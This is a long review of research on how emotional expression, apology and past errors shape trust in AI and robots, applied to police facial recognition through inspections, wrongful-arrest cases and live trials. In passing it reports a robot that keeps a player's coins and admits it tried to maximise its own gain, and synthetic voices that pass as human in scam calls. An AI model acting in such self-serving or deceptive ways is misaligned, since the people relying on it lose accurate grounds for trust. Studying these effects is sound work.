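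Emotion had the opposite effect in a game with real choices. In *The Emotional Dilemma*, Becker, Rueda and colleagues (2023) had people at the University of Hamburg play 16 rounds with a humanoid robot. In each round, both players handed over between one and ten coins, and each then decided whether to keep the other's coins or return them. Returned coins came back doubled. The study measured trust by how many coins a person handed over, and cooperation by whether they returned the robot's coins. One version of the robot reacted to the person's decision with a happy or sad face, matching gestures and exclamations such as "Hooray!" The other kept a neutral face and stated what had happened.

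The 20 people who played with the emotional robot handed over 6.38 coins on average, compared with 6.88 among the 21 who played with the neutral one. They returned the robot's coins 71% of the time, compared with 82% in the neutral group, and reported more anxiety. The differences in coins and cooperation are less certain than the paper's p-values (0.015 and 0.001) suggest, because the tests seem to have been run as if each of the 656 rounds were a separate observation, and one person's 16 choices are not independent.

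People's anxiety had almost no correlation with the coins they handed over (−0.03), which gives little support to Becker and colleagues' view that the robot's emotion made people anxious and so less trusting. Their rating of the robot's intelligence correlated more strongly with the coins (0.33), which points to cognitive trust. Becker and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that a robot with human-like reactions may seem less predictable, while a neutral one seems to follow a program. An investigator could reasonably prefer a tool that seems predictable.

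The robot kept its partner's coins only once, in the eighth of 16 rounds. In the other 15 rounds, each coin handed over earned one more, so handing over all ten every time would have earned the most. Both groups trusted the robot too little, especially the group that saw emotion. The researchers asked participants how emotional the robot seemed, but not whether they thought its emotion was genuine.

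### Sounding genuine and carrying the label "AI"

Research on voices comes closer to the question of authenticity. In the first of two experiments in Fan and Liu's *When Machines Speak with Feeling* (2025), 38 people at a Chinese university heard Mandarin sentences in five emotional tones, some from trained speakers and some from a speech generator. They identified the intended emotion in 80% of the human clips and 73% of the synthetic ones, and rated the human voices as more natural (about 5.5 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). The clips that sounded most natural tended to contain more jitter and shimmer, which are tiny irregularities in a voice's pitch and loudness.

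In the second experiment, 53 other people heard clips within short scenarios, such as a colleague criticising a project or giving personal advice. The researchers told one group that every speaker was human and the other that every speaker was an AI, but both groups heard a mixture. Those who believed the speakers were human rated their trust 1.16 points higher out of seven and their willingness to follow the advice about 15 points higher out of 100. The label affected trust most when the voice was angry. The emotion in the voice had no detectable effect on willingness to follow the advice.

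People's beliefs about the speaker mattered more than the speaker's tone. This is not quite evidence about whether the emotion seemed genuine, because Fan and Liu asked how natural a voice sounded, and a voice can sound human but insincere. The human clips were also performed by people whom the researchers had asked to sound sad or angry, so no clip had genuine feeling behind it. The analysis of the second experiment compares the labels and the emotions but not the human and synthetic clips, so it cannot show whether people trusted more natural voices more.

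Listeners are also easily misled about whether a voice is human. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested recordings of phone scams and found that people treated emotional expression as a sign of a human caller. They often mistook expressive synthetic voices for human ones and restrained human voices for synthetic ones. Designers can therefore make a synthetic voice more likely to pass as human by adding emotional expression.

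An AI's emotional appeal often depends on people not knowing that it is an AI. Dorigoni and Giardino's *The illusion of empathy* (2025) found that human-like touches improved people's opinion of AI messages, but this advantage collapsed when the source was revealed, especially in high-stakes situations. Attributing a message to ChatGPT reduced its perceived authenticity most. The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* describes an experiment in which AI partners created more closeness than human partners in deep conversations, but only while participants did not know what they were talking to. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants rated the AI's caring responses higher but still preferred to receive such responses from a human.

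An officer who uses a police application knows that it is software, so the most applicable results come from studies in which people knew they were dealing with AI. Some of these show that emotional wording still works. *Managing Anger* (2026) tested advice on reappraisal, which means rethinking a situation to change how one feels about it. People rated the advice as less effective when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. Adding emotional validation, which acknowledges that the person's anger makes sense, narrowed the gap and made the AI seem more expert.

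Warmth can therefore raise cognitive trust as well as affective trust. *Building citizen trust to enhance satisfaction* reports that empathetic wording raised both kinds of trust among 297 people in China who read scenarios about a public-service chatbot. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), an experiment with 1,256 people, human-like design made a financial adviser program's advice seem less risky by raising both kinds of trust. The size of the effect depended on how much participants knew about the subject.

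*Empathetic language in AI travel services* found that when people knew they were dealing with an AI, wording that showed an understanding of their situation persuaded them more than wording that claimed to share their feelings. This may be because people doubt that software has feelings but accept that it can process what they tell it. Similarly, the emergency officials responded more to advice that matched their reasoning than to advice that sympathised with them.

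### Human-likeness and the uncanny valley

People usually like a machine more as it looks or sounds more human, up to a point. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that affection drops sharply when a machine seems almost human, and recovers only when people can hardly tell it from a person. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Researchers still dispute whether it exists as he described it, and some attribute the unease to other features, such as signs of illness or death.

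Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, 41 of which tested the link between them. Of these, 17 found a direct effect of uncanniness on trust, 24 found an indirect or conditional effect, and 10 found none, with some studies counted in two groups. The reviewers accepted each study's own claim to have produced the effect, so the totals probably overstate the evidence for it.

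Perhaps the strongest evidence comes from experiments by Mathur and Reichling, who showed people pictures of robots' faces and asked how much of up to 100 virtual dollars they would entrust to each robot. People entrusted less to robots whose faces fell in the uncanny valley, whatever emotion the faces displayed. Another study suggests that the effect would be weaker in a professional setting. Jung and colleagues asked 505 people about increasingly humanlike robots and found that trust dipped less when the robot was a tutor, a job that needs expertise, than when it was a hotel receptionist. In a study by Tu and colleagues, people over 60 showed no dip at all.

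Only seven of the 53 studies measured behaviour as well as opinions. Five of those used pictures or imagined situations, and the other two used live interaction but measured how competent the robot seemed rather than trust. The review also describes work by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in a more human-like agent, but how far they relied on its advice depended on the quality of the advice.

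Most police software has no face, so the uncanny valley will rarely arise in an investigation. It could matter for robots or for video avatars that question witnesses. According to Mallick's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Strengthening the Bonds Between Us*, people seem to prefer robot colleagues that have realistic voices and make eye contact but still look like robots.

### Apology and remorse after a mistake

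People trust a machine less after it fails, and the emotional expression designers most often use to regain that trust is an apology. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested a robot's apology with 30 students at Virginia Tech. The four-legged robot, which had an arm and a small screen, did two jobs modelled on construction work: fetching foam bricks and going to a store to count how many were left. It showed a happy face after a success. After a planned failure, it showed a sad face and played a spoken apology and a request for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage, starting at 65.3 before they worked with the robot.

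| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The researchers express the repair as a share of the trust that the failure had cost:

share recovered = (trust after apology − trust after failure) ÷ (trust after success − trust after failure)

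This is (65.6 − 57.0) ÷ (76.5 − 57.0) = 8.6 ÷ 19.5, or 44%, for fetching and 7.7 ÷ 20.1, or 38%, for counting. Counting is more like an investigator's use of software, because the person depends on information they have not checked.

Every participant received the apology, so it is unclear how much trust would have returned without one. Some people may have decided that one failure didn't matter much. The researchers also combined the sad face, the spoken apology and the request for a second chance, so the effect of each can't be isolated.

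In the more detailed results, ratings of the robot's competence and consistency fell to the low 50s after it failed to fetch bricks, and the apology raised them only to the low 60s. Ratings of its warmth fell to the mid-60s and then rose to the high 70s. Participants seem to have found the robot pleasant again while still doubting its work, which is sensible, because the apology had not shown that the robot would do any better. The apology lowered trust further in the first task among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, and had little effect on the five with the most positive attitudes.

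In the eighth round of the Hamburg coin game, the robot kept its partner's coins, then admitted that it had perhaps tried too hard to maximise its own total. Among people who played the neutral robot, the average number of coins fell from 7.95 in that round to 6.00 in the next (p = 0.039). There was no significant fall among people who played the emotional robot. Becker and colleagues suggest that emotional robots may recover better from a breach of trust, but this group trusted the robot less on average from the start, so their trust had less room to fall.

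Trust may survive an error even when the machine doesn't mention it. Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022), in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, showed people videos of a robot that turned either to look at an object or in a random direction. In one experiment, with 110 people, the robot then spoke some facts about the object, and turning randomly made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.18). In the other, with 117 people, the robot was silent, and turning randomly lowered trust. Krantz and colleagues conclude that speech almost removed the loss, perhaps by making the robot seem more intelligent. The comparison is weak because people in the first experiment had read that it was about the robot's voice, so they may have ignored where it was looking. Also, finding a significant effect in one experiment but not in the other does not show that the two effects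 differ.

### Whether an apology has to seem sincere

Between people, an apology helps partly because someone who is plainly upset about a mistake probably did not intend it and will probably take more care. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Do Emotional Expressions Impact Cooperation?* reports a simulation in which agents earn reputations by helping or refusing to help one another. Agents that failed to cooperate by accident and expressed regret kept their good reputation. Agents that faked cooperative emotions gained little in the end, because the others identified and punished them. Expressions of regret supported cooperation because, over many encounters, they predicted an agent's behaviour fairly reliably.

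A scripted apology lacks that link. The robot at Virginia Tech would have played the same words whatever had caused its failure, and whether or not the cause was still there. If an apology sounded more sincere, people might trust the robot more, but they would know no more about how well it would do its next job. Naderi and colleagues combined a face with a voice partly because earlier work suggested that people use one to check the sincerity of the other. All their participants saw the same performance, so the results do not show whether it had to seem sincere to work. Fan and Liu's results do not show this either, because their clips contained no apologies for errors.

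How sincere a program's message seems probably matters less to an investigator than what it contains. After a false match, the message "I am sorry for the mistake" does not help a detective judge when to doubt the next one. A notice that the match was false because the camera was above the suspect's head could help her, even without an apology, because she would know to be careful with other images from that angle.

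### Why more trust need not mean better calibration

Suppose an officer uses a program with a plain display and accepts 60% of its right suggestions and 40% of its wrong ones, so she can tell them apart a little. The developer then adds a warm, concerned voice, and she starts to accept 75% of the right ones. If the voice is unrelated to whether a suggestion is right, it has made her more willing to accept suggestions but no better at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory calls this a change in criterion without a change in sensitivity. With her sensitivity unchanged, she will also accept about 57% of the wrong suggestions.

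Whether she makes better decisions depends on how good the program is.

| Right suggestions out of 200 | Extra right ones accepted | Extra wrong ones accepted | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 24 | 7 | +17 |
| 100 | 15 | 17 | −2 |
| 40 | 6 | 27 | −21 |

A voice that raises an officer's or examiner's trust in a program helps them if the program is accurate and harms them if it is poor. Even an accurate program handles some cases badly, and the voice would raise their trust in those cases too.

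People often give good advice too little weight, as Carragher and Hancock's participants did, and an aid with a friendlier voice might have led them to give its advice closer to the weight it deserved. But a designer could give a bad aid the same friendly voice.

Emotional expression could help people calibrate their trust if it varied with the quality of the advice. A voice might sound hesitant when a similarity score was close to the threshold and confident when it was far above it. But people working with an AI teammate in Mallick and colleagues' study wanted stronger positive emotion to reduce their sense of risk, which could make them less cautious. A hesitant tone would also be vaguer than the score, and the score itself did not help Ng's participants spot wrong advice.

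### How far the results carry to investigators

None of these experiments was designed to study investigators. Most participants were students or volunteers, and the tasks involved games, imagined teams and everyday advice. The emergency officials are the best guide to how a police officer would react because they also answer for their decisions and, like the Dutch officers, gave more credit to advice that agreed with their own reasoning. On that evidence, emotional wording might make an officer somewhat more willing to accept a suggestion, but agreement with the officer's own view would have a larger effect.

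The results on apology and human-likeness apply less well to police work. A student who lends a robot a few coins or waits for a foam brick risks almost nothing, while a detective who acts on a wrong name may harm an innocent person. Her department may also require corroboration, which limits what she can do on trust alone. But she may use the same program for years, and these laboratory sessions were all too short for anything like a working relationship to develop.

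Emotional expression could matter most in interviews, because a good interviewer shows empathy to encourage a witness to talk. If a program with a sympathetic voice asked the questions, the witness would decide how much to tell it, and the officer would decide whether to believe its summary of the witness's account. The voice could encourage the witness to say more. But an officer who listened to the conversation might, like the people who rated the validating AI as more expert, take the program's good manner as a sign that its summary was accurate. She would have to compare the summary with the recording to find out whether it was.

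## What records and observation show about systems in use

Case files, inspections and field observation can show whether officers who accept an AI system's match go on to arrest someone, and on what evidence. Experiments don't show this because they end when a participant gives an answer. Records and observation cover real decisions, but researchers rarely know whether the match was correct, and they usually see only the cases that someone wrote down or complained about.

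### What corroboration requires

In England and Wales, the corroboration rule is based on treating a face match as intelligence (information that can direct an enquiry), not as evidence.

Further evidence adds more when it is independent of the search. Suppose a match leaves a one in three chance that a candidate is the robber, or odds of 1 to 2, and phone records then put his phone near the shop at the time of the robbery. If the chance of this is 60% for the robber and 2% for an innocent man, the records multiply the odds by 30, to 15 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%.

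Suppose the detective instead shows the matched man's photograph to a witness, who picks him out. A witness might pick out the robber 70% of the time, but might also pick out an innocent man 50% of the time if the software chose him because he looks like the robber. The odds that the man is the robber rise only to 0.7 to 1, a probability of about 41%. The records of both cases would show a match and a second piece of evidence.

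British procedure adds another check, in which a trained operator compares the returned photographs with the original image and passes a confirmed match to the investigating officer. This makes an obvious mismatch less likely, but an investigator could mistake it for corroboration. The operator is judging the same resemblance again and has no evidence from the comparison of where the candidate was that day.

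### The inspection of British forces

HMICFRS published its report on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces (the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey) in March and April of that year.

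Experienced investigators generally knew the software's limits and knew that they needed to corroborate a match. Less experienced ones often understood this less well, and some did not know that a match was intelligence that required further enquiries. Inspectors also found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. In "a small number of cases", officers had relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

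That phrase is the closest the published findings come to a frequency. Nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many cases the inspectors examined, and seven forces can't represent all forces. The inspection is good evidence that over-reliance happens in British forces, but weak evidence of how often.

Biometric Update reports that 779 users of the Police National Database, 13% of those eligible, replied to a Home Office survey published at the same time. About a third wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Because so few of those eligible replied, the true shares could be quite different. The survey also measured what users know and not what they do, so it does not show whether officers follow the rule or check suspects' alibis.

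Less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches. If they understand the results less well, the people most likely to misread a match request a disproportionate share of searches.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC gives the results, which account for all 43 forces in England and Wales.

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
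| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

At most 12 forces had therefore shown that they met the requirement. In *Facial recognition in policing*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, reported similar unevenness in the five forces it audited.

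Poor records also limited what the inspectors could find out. Tests in 2024 had shown that the national database's algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers asked HMICFRS to look at whether this disparity had affected people. The inspectors could not say for certain whether it had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes much police use of the technology, summarised the report more severely, saying that some officers treated the software's "probability scoring" as entirely accurate. The criticism of the officers is fair, but the phrase confuses a similarity score with a probability.

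### American arrests without other evidence

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025) examined American police files for arrests based on uncorroborated facial recognition matches. Most departments do not have to report that they use facial recognition, and few keep detailed records of it. The reporters found 23 departments with detailed records. In 15 of them, officers had arrested people based on a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against department policy. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

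The finding is more direct than the British survey because it concerns what officers did. But 15 of 23 (65%) is a share of departments, not of arrests. A department is counted if it made even one uncorroborated arrest, however many arrests it made after face matches.

The other eight departments may not always have followed the rule. A file may record that a witness identified the suspect but omit that the software had selected the photograph the witness saw. It may also leave out the search altogether, so that the arrest looks like ordinary detective work. The 23 departments are also unusual in having kept detailed records. Departments that document their searches may be more careful in other ways, so the many that don't could well follow the rule less often.

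### Wrongful arrests

Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes an arrest that an ordinary enquiry could have prevented. Police investigating a bank fraud in North Dakota had an image of a suspect. A facial recognition program that searches billions of photographs taken from the internet matched it to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee.

Officers arrested her at home on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She was held in a Tennessee county jail until October, when the authorities sent her to North Dakota, and then in a jail in Fargo until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December, after 163 days in custody. She left the jail in winter, wearing the summer clothes she had been arrested in, and relied on donations to get as far as Chicago.

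Lipps had never been to North Dakota, knew nobody there, and had proof she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The software's supplier said independent corroboration by trained professionals was required. Vagle writes that it is unclear how much corroboration took place before the warrant. West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI tools. Their chief said they had changed their AI policies, as Detroit's police had done after similar arrests.

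The partner agency's role helps explain how this happened. When one agency runs the search and another builds the case, each may assume that the other has checked the result. People can then rely on the result without trusting the software much, because each of them trusts the person before them.

No public body keeps a count of such arrests in the United States. Journalists, lawyers and civil liberties groups compile lists from lawsuits, court files and news reports. The Washington Post knew of at least eight when it published its investigation in January 2025. Vagle cites reports of at least three others, of Lipps and of men in New York and Orlando, which brings the total to at least 11. New York's police now require corroboration.

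Counts differ partly because they stop at different dates and include different kinds of cases. In some cases a witness confirmed the software's choice, so it is debatable whether the software caused the arrest. Vagle's examples also include errors by commercial systems, such as those shops use, that led to arrests or investigations. A list of lawsuits leaves out anyone who did not sue.

*Who polices policing AI?* (New Statesman, 2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton. Software used by Thames Valley Police had matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. According to Big Brother Watch, police held him for nine hours. The group also mentions a roofer from north-west London whose case reached court.

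### Observers at London's live trials

Nobody outside the police saw officers accept these matches. Fussey and Murray (2019) saw officers accept other matches while observing six deployments in 2018 and 2019 for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They watched the control room and the officers on the street.

Officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless they saw a reason not to, although they were supposed to check whether there was any reason for a stop at all. This tendency has been called a "presumption to intervene".

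The system produced 42 alerts that the researchers could assess. Operators judged 16 not credible and decided to act on the other 26. Officers stopped 22 people, and the other four disappeared into the crowd. Checks showed that the system had been right about eight of the people stopped and wrong about 14.

These figures suggest that officers did not simply obey the system. Nobody checked the 16 dismissed alerts, but if all of them were wrong, operators caught 16 of 30 wrong alerts (53%) and let through all eight correct ones. Leaving aside the four people who got away, their review raised the share of correct alerts from 8 in 38 (21%) to 8 in 22 (36%). Operators could tell good alerts from bad ones to some extent, but they still sent officers to stop people when the system was more likely to be wrong than right.

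A stop is a much smaller step than an arrest, and police might accept several mistaken stops to find one wanted person. Still, those 14 people had to prove who they were because of an error they had not made. Judging whether the officers were badly calibrated requires knowing how likely they thought each alert was to be right, which the observers could not measure directly.

### Which error rate an officer needs

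Live systems have improved greatly since those trials. Western Australia's police ran a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or beside marked vehicles. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports that by September the system had scanned 905,117 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final totals.

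Biometric Update has reported on the use of facial recognition by two British police forces. *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) covers 38 deployments in Essex. *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025) includes the first use in South Wales, at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
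|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, to September 2026 | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, 2023 to 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| Cardiff, 2017 | not reported | 2,632 | 2,554 | not reported | 97% |

The Western Australian police publicised the share of faces that the system flagged by mistake. In the September figures, a passer-by's chance of being flagged by mistake was about one in 113,000 (905,117 ÷ 8).

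An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Eight of the 209 alerts were wrong, or about one in 26. The other 904,908 faces produced no alert, so they don't affect that likelihood. If she applied the published 0.0009% to this person, she would underestimate the chance of a mistake by a factor of more than 4,000. With so few errors, the one-in-26 figure is also uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the whole trial runs from about 1.6% to 5.8%.

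The share of wrong alerts also changes from place to place, because it depends on how many wanted people walk past:

share of alerts that are wrong = wrong alerts ÷ (wrong alerts + correct alerts)

At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, or about seven per 100,000 faces, compared with 21 per 100,000 over the whole trial. If it made mistakes there at its average rate per face, one or two of the 15 alerts (about 10%) would have been wrong. In that case, an officer at this family show should have been more doubtful of an alert than the trial's overall share of wrong alerts suggests, even though the software was the same.

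Civil Liberties Australia proposed a third figure. Its chief executive, Bill Rowlings, argued that nobody would know the error rate until the courts had dealt with the 122 people arrested, and that if half were not convicted, it would be 50%. He was right to reject the share of faces, but convictions don't measure whether the system identified people correctly. A court can acquit someone the system identified correctly if, for instance, the evidence for the original charge was weak.

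Police commissioner Col Blanch said that officers arrested none of the nine people wrongly flagged, and that each alert led to a conversation with the person, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026). Those conversations caught the mistakes, which implies that the check on the screen had stopped none of the nine alerts, or that the published total leaves out any false alerts the check did stop.

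Like the officers in London, these officers presumed they should intervene, but their presumption was far better justified. When about 97 in 100 alerts are right, it is reasonable to approach the person and ask. In London, the same presumption led to more mistaken stops than correct ones.

### Why live error rates don't apply to retrospective searches

An investigator might hear that facial recognition is now wrong about 3% of the time and assume that this applies to a match from a stored image. Neither the error rate as a share of faces nor the error rate as a share of alerts supports that assumption.

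A live facial recognition system reports a face only when it passes a strict threshold against a short watchlist, while a retrospective search can return lookalikes even if the right person is not in the database. A rate per passer-by cannot be calculated for retrospective searches, which produce lists of candidates rather than alerts.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) covers 4,006 searches in 2023–24, of which about 80 (2%) gave a positive match. If each search returned ten faces, which is an assumed figure, investigators would have had about 40,000 candidates, of which about one in 500 was a positive match.

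An investigator needs to know how often a match that an operator has confirmed and passed on turns out to be the right person. British forces cannot provide this figure. HMICFRS found that they often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to investigations.

Errors are also easier to catch during a live stop. Someone stopped on a street in Perth can show a driving licence within minutes. Choudhury and Lipps were elsewhere when police accepted the match, and could not defend themselves until officers came to arrest them. In cases like theirs, the investigator has to do the checking that happens almost automatically in a live stop.

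### How much room the organisation leaves

An officer's reliance also depends on what the organisation permits. *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations* (Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels, 2021) compared how police in Berlin and Amsterdam used software that predicts where crimes will happen. In Berlin, the predictions became part of a hierarchy that left officers little discretion, which the researchers call an "algorithmic cage". In Amsterdam, the software worked more like an "algorithmic colleague", and officers weighed its suggestions against their professional knowledge.

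How often officers follow each system reflects the two organisations as much as the officers' trust. A Berlin officer who goes to the area marked on the map may think the prediction is worthless. The two cities differ in software, law and police culture, so comparing them can't establish which difference produced the contrast. But the case studies show that giving officers a prediction does not by itself determine how they will treat it.

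Organisations also decide how many mistakes reach an investigator. After the 2024 tests of the British algorithm, police leaders raised the threshold a photograph had to pass to count as a possible match. This reduced false matches but also successful ones. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month after operational police complained.

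Lowering the threshold was defensible if investigators would reliably catch the extra false matches. That assumption is doubtful, because inspectors found evidence that some less experienced investigators did not know they had to check. An investigator who receives a confirmed match would not necessarily know where the threshold was, or that her superiors had accepted more errors to get more leads.

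### Whether police surrender their judgement

Vagle sees cases like Lipps's as signs of a wider problem. He draws on agnotology, the study of how ignorance is produced and maintained, and on cognitive surrender, which means accepting a machine's answer in place of one's own reasoning. He argues that police set aside slow and expensive enquiries for the quick answer of an "oracular" program whose workings they do not know. Because the program has no agency, it cannot be held responsible for the result, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

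The Lipps case and the arrests in the 15 departments the Washington Post covered fit this well. Most of those departments already required corroboration, so a missing policy cannot explain the arrests there. An officer who writes "100% match" is no longer considering that the result might be wrong.

Other evidence suggests that police do not always defer to AI systems. London's operators rejected more than a third of the alerts they saw. Experienced British investigators generally understood the software's limits. In the experiments, most Dutch officers kept their own choice of escape route when a system contradicted it. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained figures showing that the force identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025, 2,126 of them (about 20%) using software. He uses them to argue for spending more on staff. The figures show that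 human recognition remains common, but not whether officers question the software when they use it.

The failures could also have causes other than surrender. An investigator who does not know the rule needs training. One who knows the rule but lacks the time to follow it needs fewer cases, or a supervisor who refuses to authorise an arrest without other evidence. One who assumes that a partner agency has already checked may be trusting colleagues too much, rather than software. In all three cases, the file would show a match and an arrest, with no other work between them. Vagle's term describes that missing work but does not explain why it is missing.

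The evidence supports his point about ignorance more strongly than his point about surrender. Fewer than a third of forces in England and Wales could show that they had audited enough searches. The government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Without such audits and records, officers cannot learn how accurate their systems are, so even a conscientious officer would struggle to judge how much to trust them.

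### What known failures leave out

Nearly all the individual cases in this record are failures, because the four ways an officer can respond to a match leave very different traces.

| What the officer does | Usual trace |
|---|---|
| Follows a correct match | An arrest or charge, often counted as a success |
| Follows a wrong match | Dropped charges, a complaint or a lawsuit, if the error comes to light |
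| Rejects a wrong match | Little beyond the record of the search |
| Rejects a correct match | An unsolved case |

A list of wrongful arrests does not show how often investigators act on wrong matches. Suppose two forces each have five known wrongful arrests, all from wrong matches, but investigators received ten wrong matches in the first force and 1,000 in the second. The first force acted on half of its wrong matches and the second on one in 200.

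The list of known wrongful arrests is also incomplete. Lipps could prove where she had been, but someone who was at home alone on the night of a burglary may have no way to show that the match was wrong, and may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. A defendant who never learns that software produced his name has no reason to challenge the match. There is no reliable way to estimate the true number from the known cases.

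Counts of successes are also incomplete. The Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people with the help of live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, but that figure does not show how many of these people officers would have found without the technology, or how many alerts the operators rightly dismissed.

Some of the missing decisions are counted in published totals. The 98% of Scottish searches that gave no positive match include searches for people who were not in the database. They probably also include searches where an operator correctly rejected the whole list and others where the operator missed the right face. The published total does not separate these cases.

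## How earlier errors change willingness to use AI in investigations

An officer who learns that the software made a wrong match, in her own case or in another force, may use it differently afterwards. Her department may also change its rules after an error, and she may then search less often even if her opinion of the software hasn't changed. Both appear in police records simply as fewer searches. Researchers have studied the effect of errors on trust mainly with students and online volunteers, while the evidence from police forces is mostly about rules.

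### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In three of its five studies, people in a university laboratory used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, online participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. People's average error was 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97% larger in the airline task.

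In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's predictions beside the correct answers, a person's predictions (usually their own), both, or neither. Each participant then chose whether the model or the person would make the predictions that determined a cash bonus. In all four studies, participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose it. When the researchers counted only people who had seen the model do better, the effect was significant in three of the four studies (p = 0.11 in the other).

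Some of the lost confidence was deserved. In the largest study, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed about six. People who had watched it work expected about 15. They expected about nine from themselves, when people actually managed about two. Their expectations of the model were more accurate and still higher than their expectations of themselves, yet they were less willing to bet on it. Among people who expected more perfect predictions from the model than from themselves, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

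Participants in the experiment had to accept the model's predictions completely or not at all, a choice investigators rarely face. A detective who has seen a false match can still run a search and treat the result with more suspicion. A false match is also harder to forget than the model's mistakes, because it names the wrong person rather than, for example, ranking a state four places too high.

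### How trust recovers

Dietvorst and colleagues measured a single choice, so their results do not show whether trust returns. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Participants' stated trust fell after an error, whether it came early or late, and recovered quickly. Their reliance on the advice fell only after an early error, and it also recovered.

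Reacting more strongly to an early error can be good calibration. Suppose someone knows nothing about a system's accuracy and estimates it with a simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession:

estimated accuracy = (right answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

Before the system gives any answers, the estimate of its accuracy is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If the first answer is wrong, the estimate falls to 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. If the system first gives 12 right answers, the estimate rises to 13 ÷ 14, or 93%, and a wrong answer then lowers it only to 13 ÷ 15, or 87%. An officer whose force has tested the software on thousands of similar images has even less reason to react to one mistake.

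In another experiment, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated prison terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. They trusted an accurate model more than an inaccurate one. Their reliance did not decline over the 20 cases, and their stated trust in the accurate model rose.

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who learned the result of each case generally trusted an AI more as they watched it perform well, but their trust dropped immediately after a single case in which it did worse than they did. Their next predictions then tended to be less accurate. This comes from an exploratory analysis that was not designed to establish whether the loss of trust caused the worse predictions.

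There is also evidence against the idea that people punish algorithms more than humans for errors. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) compared people's use of financial advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Adoption began at about the same level (57.7% for the algorithm and 56% for the human), and the algorithm was about 16 points ahead by the seventh day. After a failure that day, adoption fell to 54% for the algorithm and 56% for the human. By the tenth day it had recovered to 65% and 58%, and the difference was not significant. Adoption of the algorithm fell further, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, but only because it had risen more beforehand, and people did not end up avoiding it. The participants worked on an online platform, and the researchers note that they may be unusually comfortable with technology.

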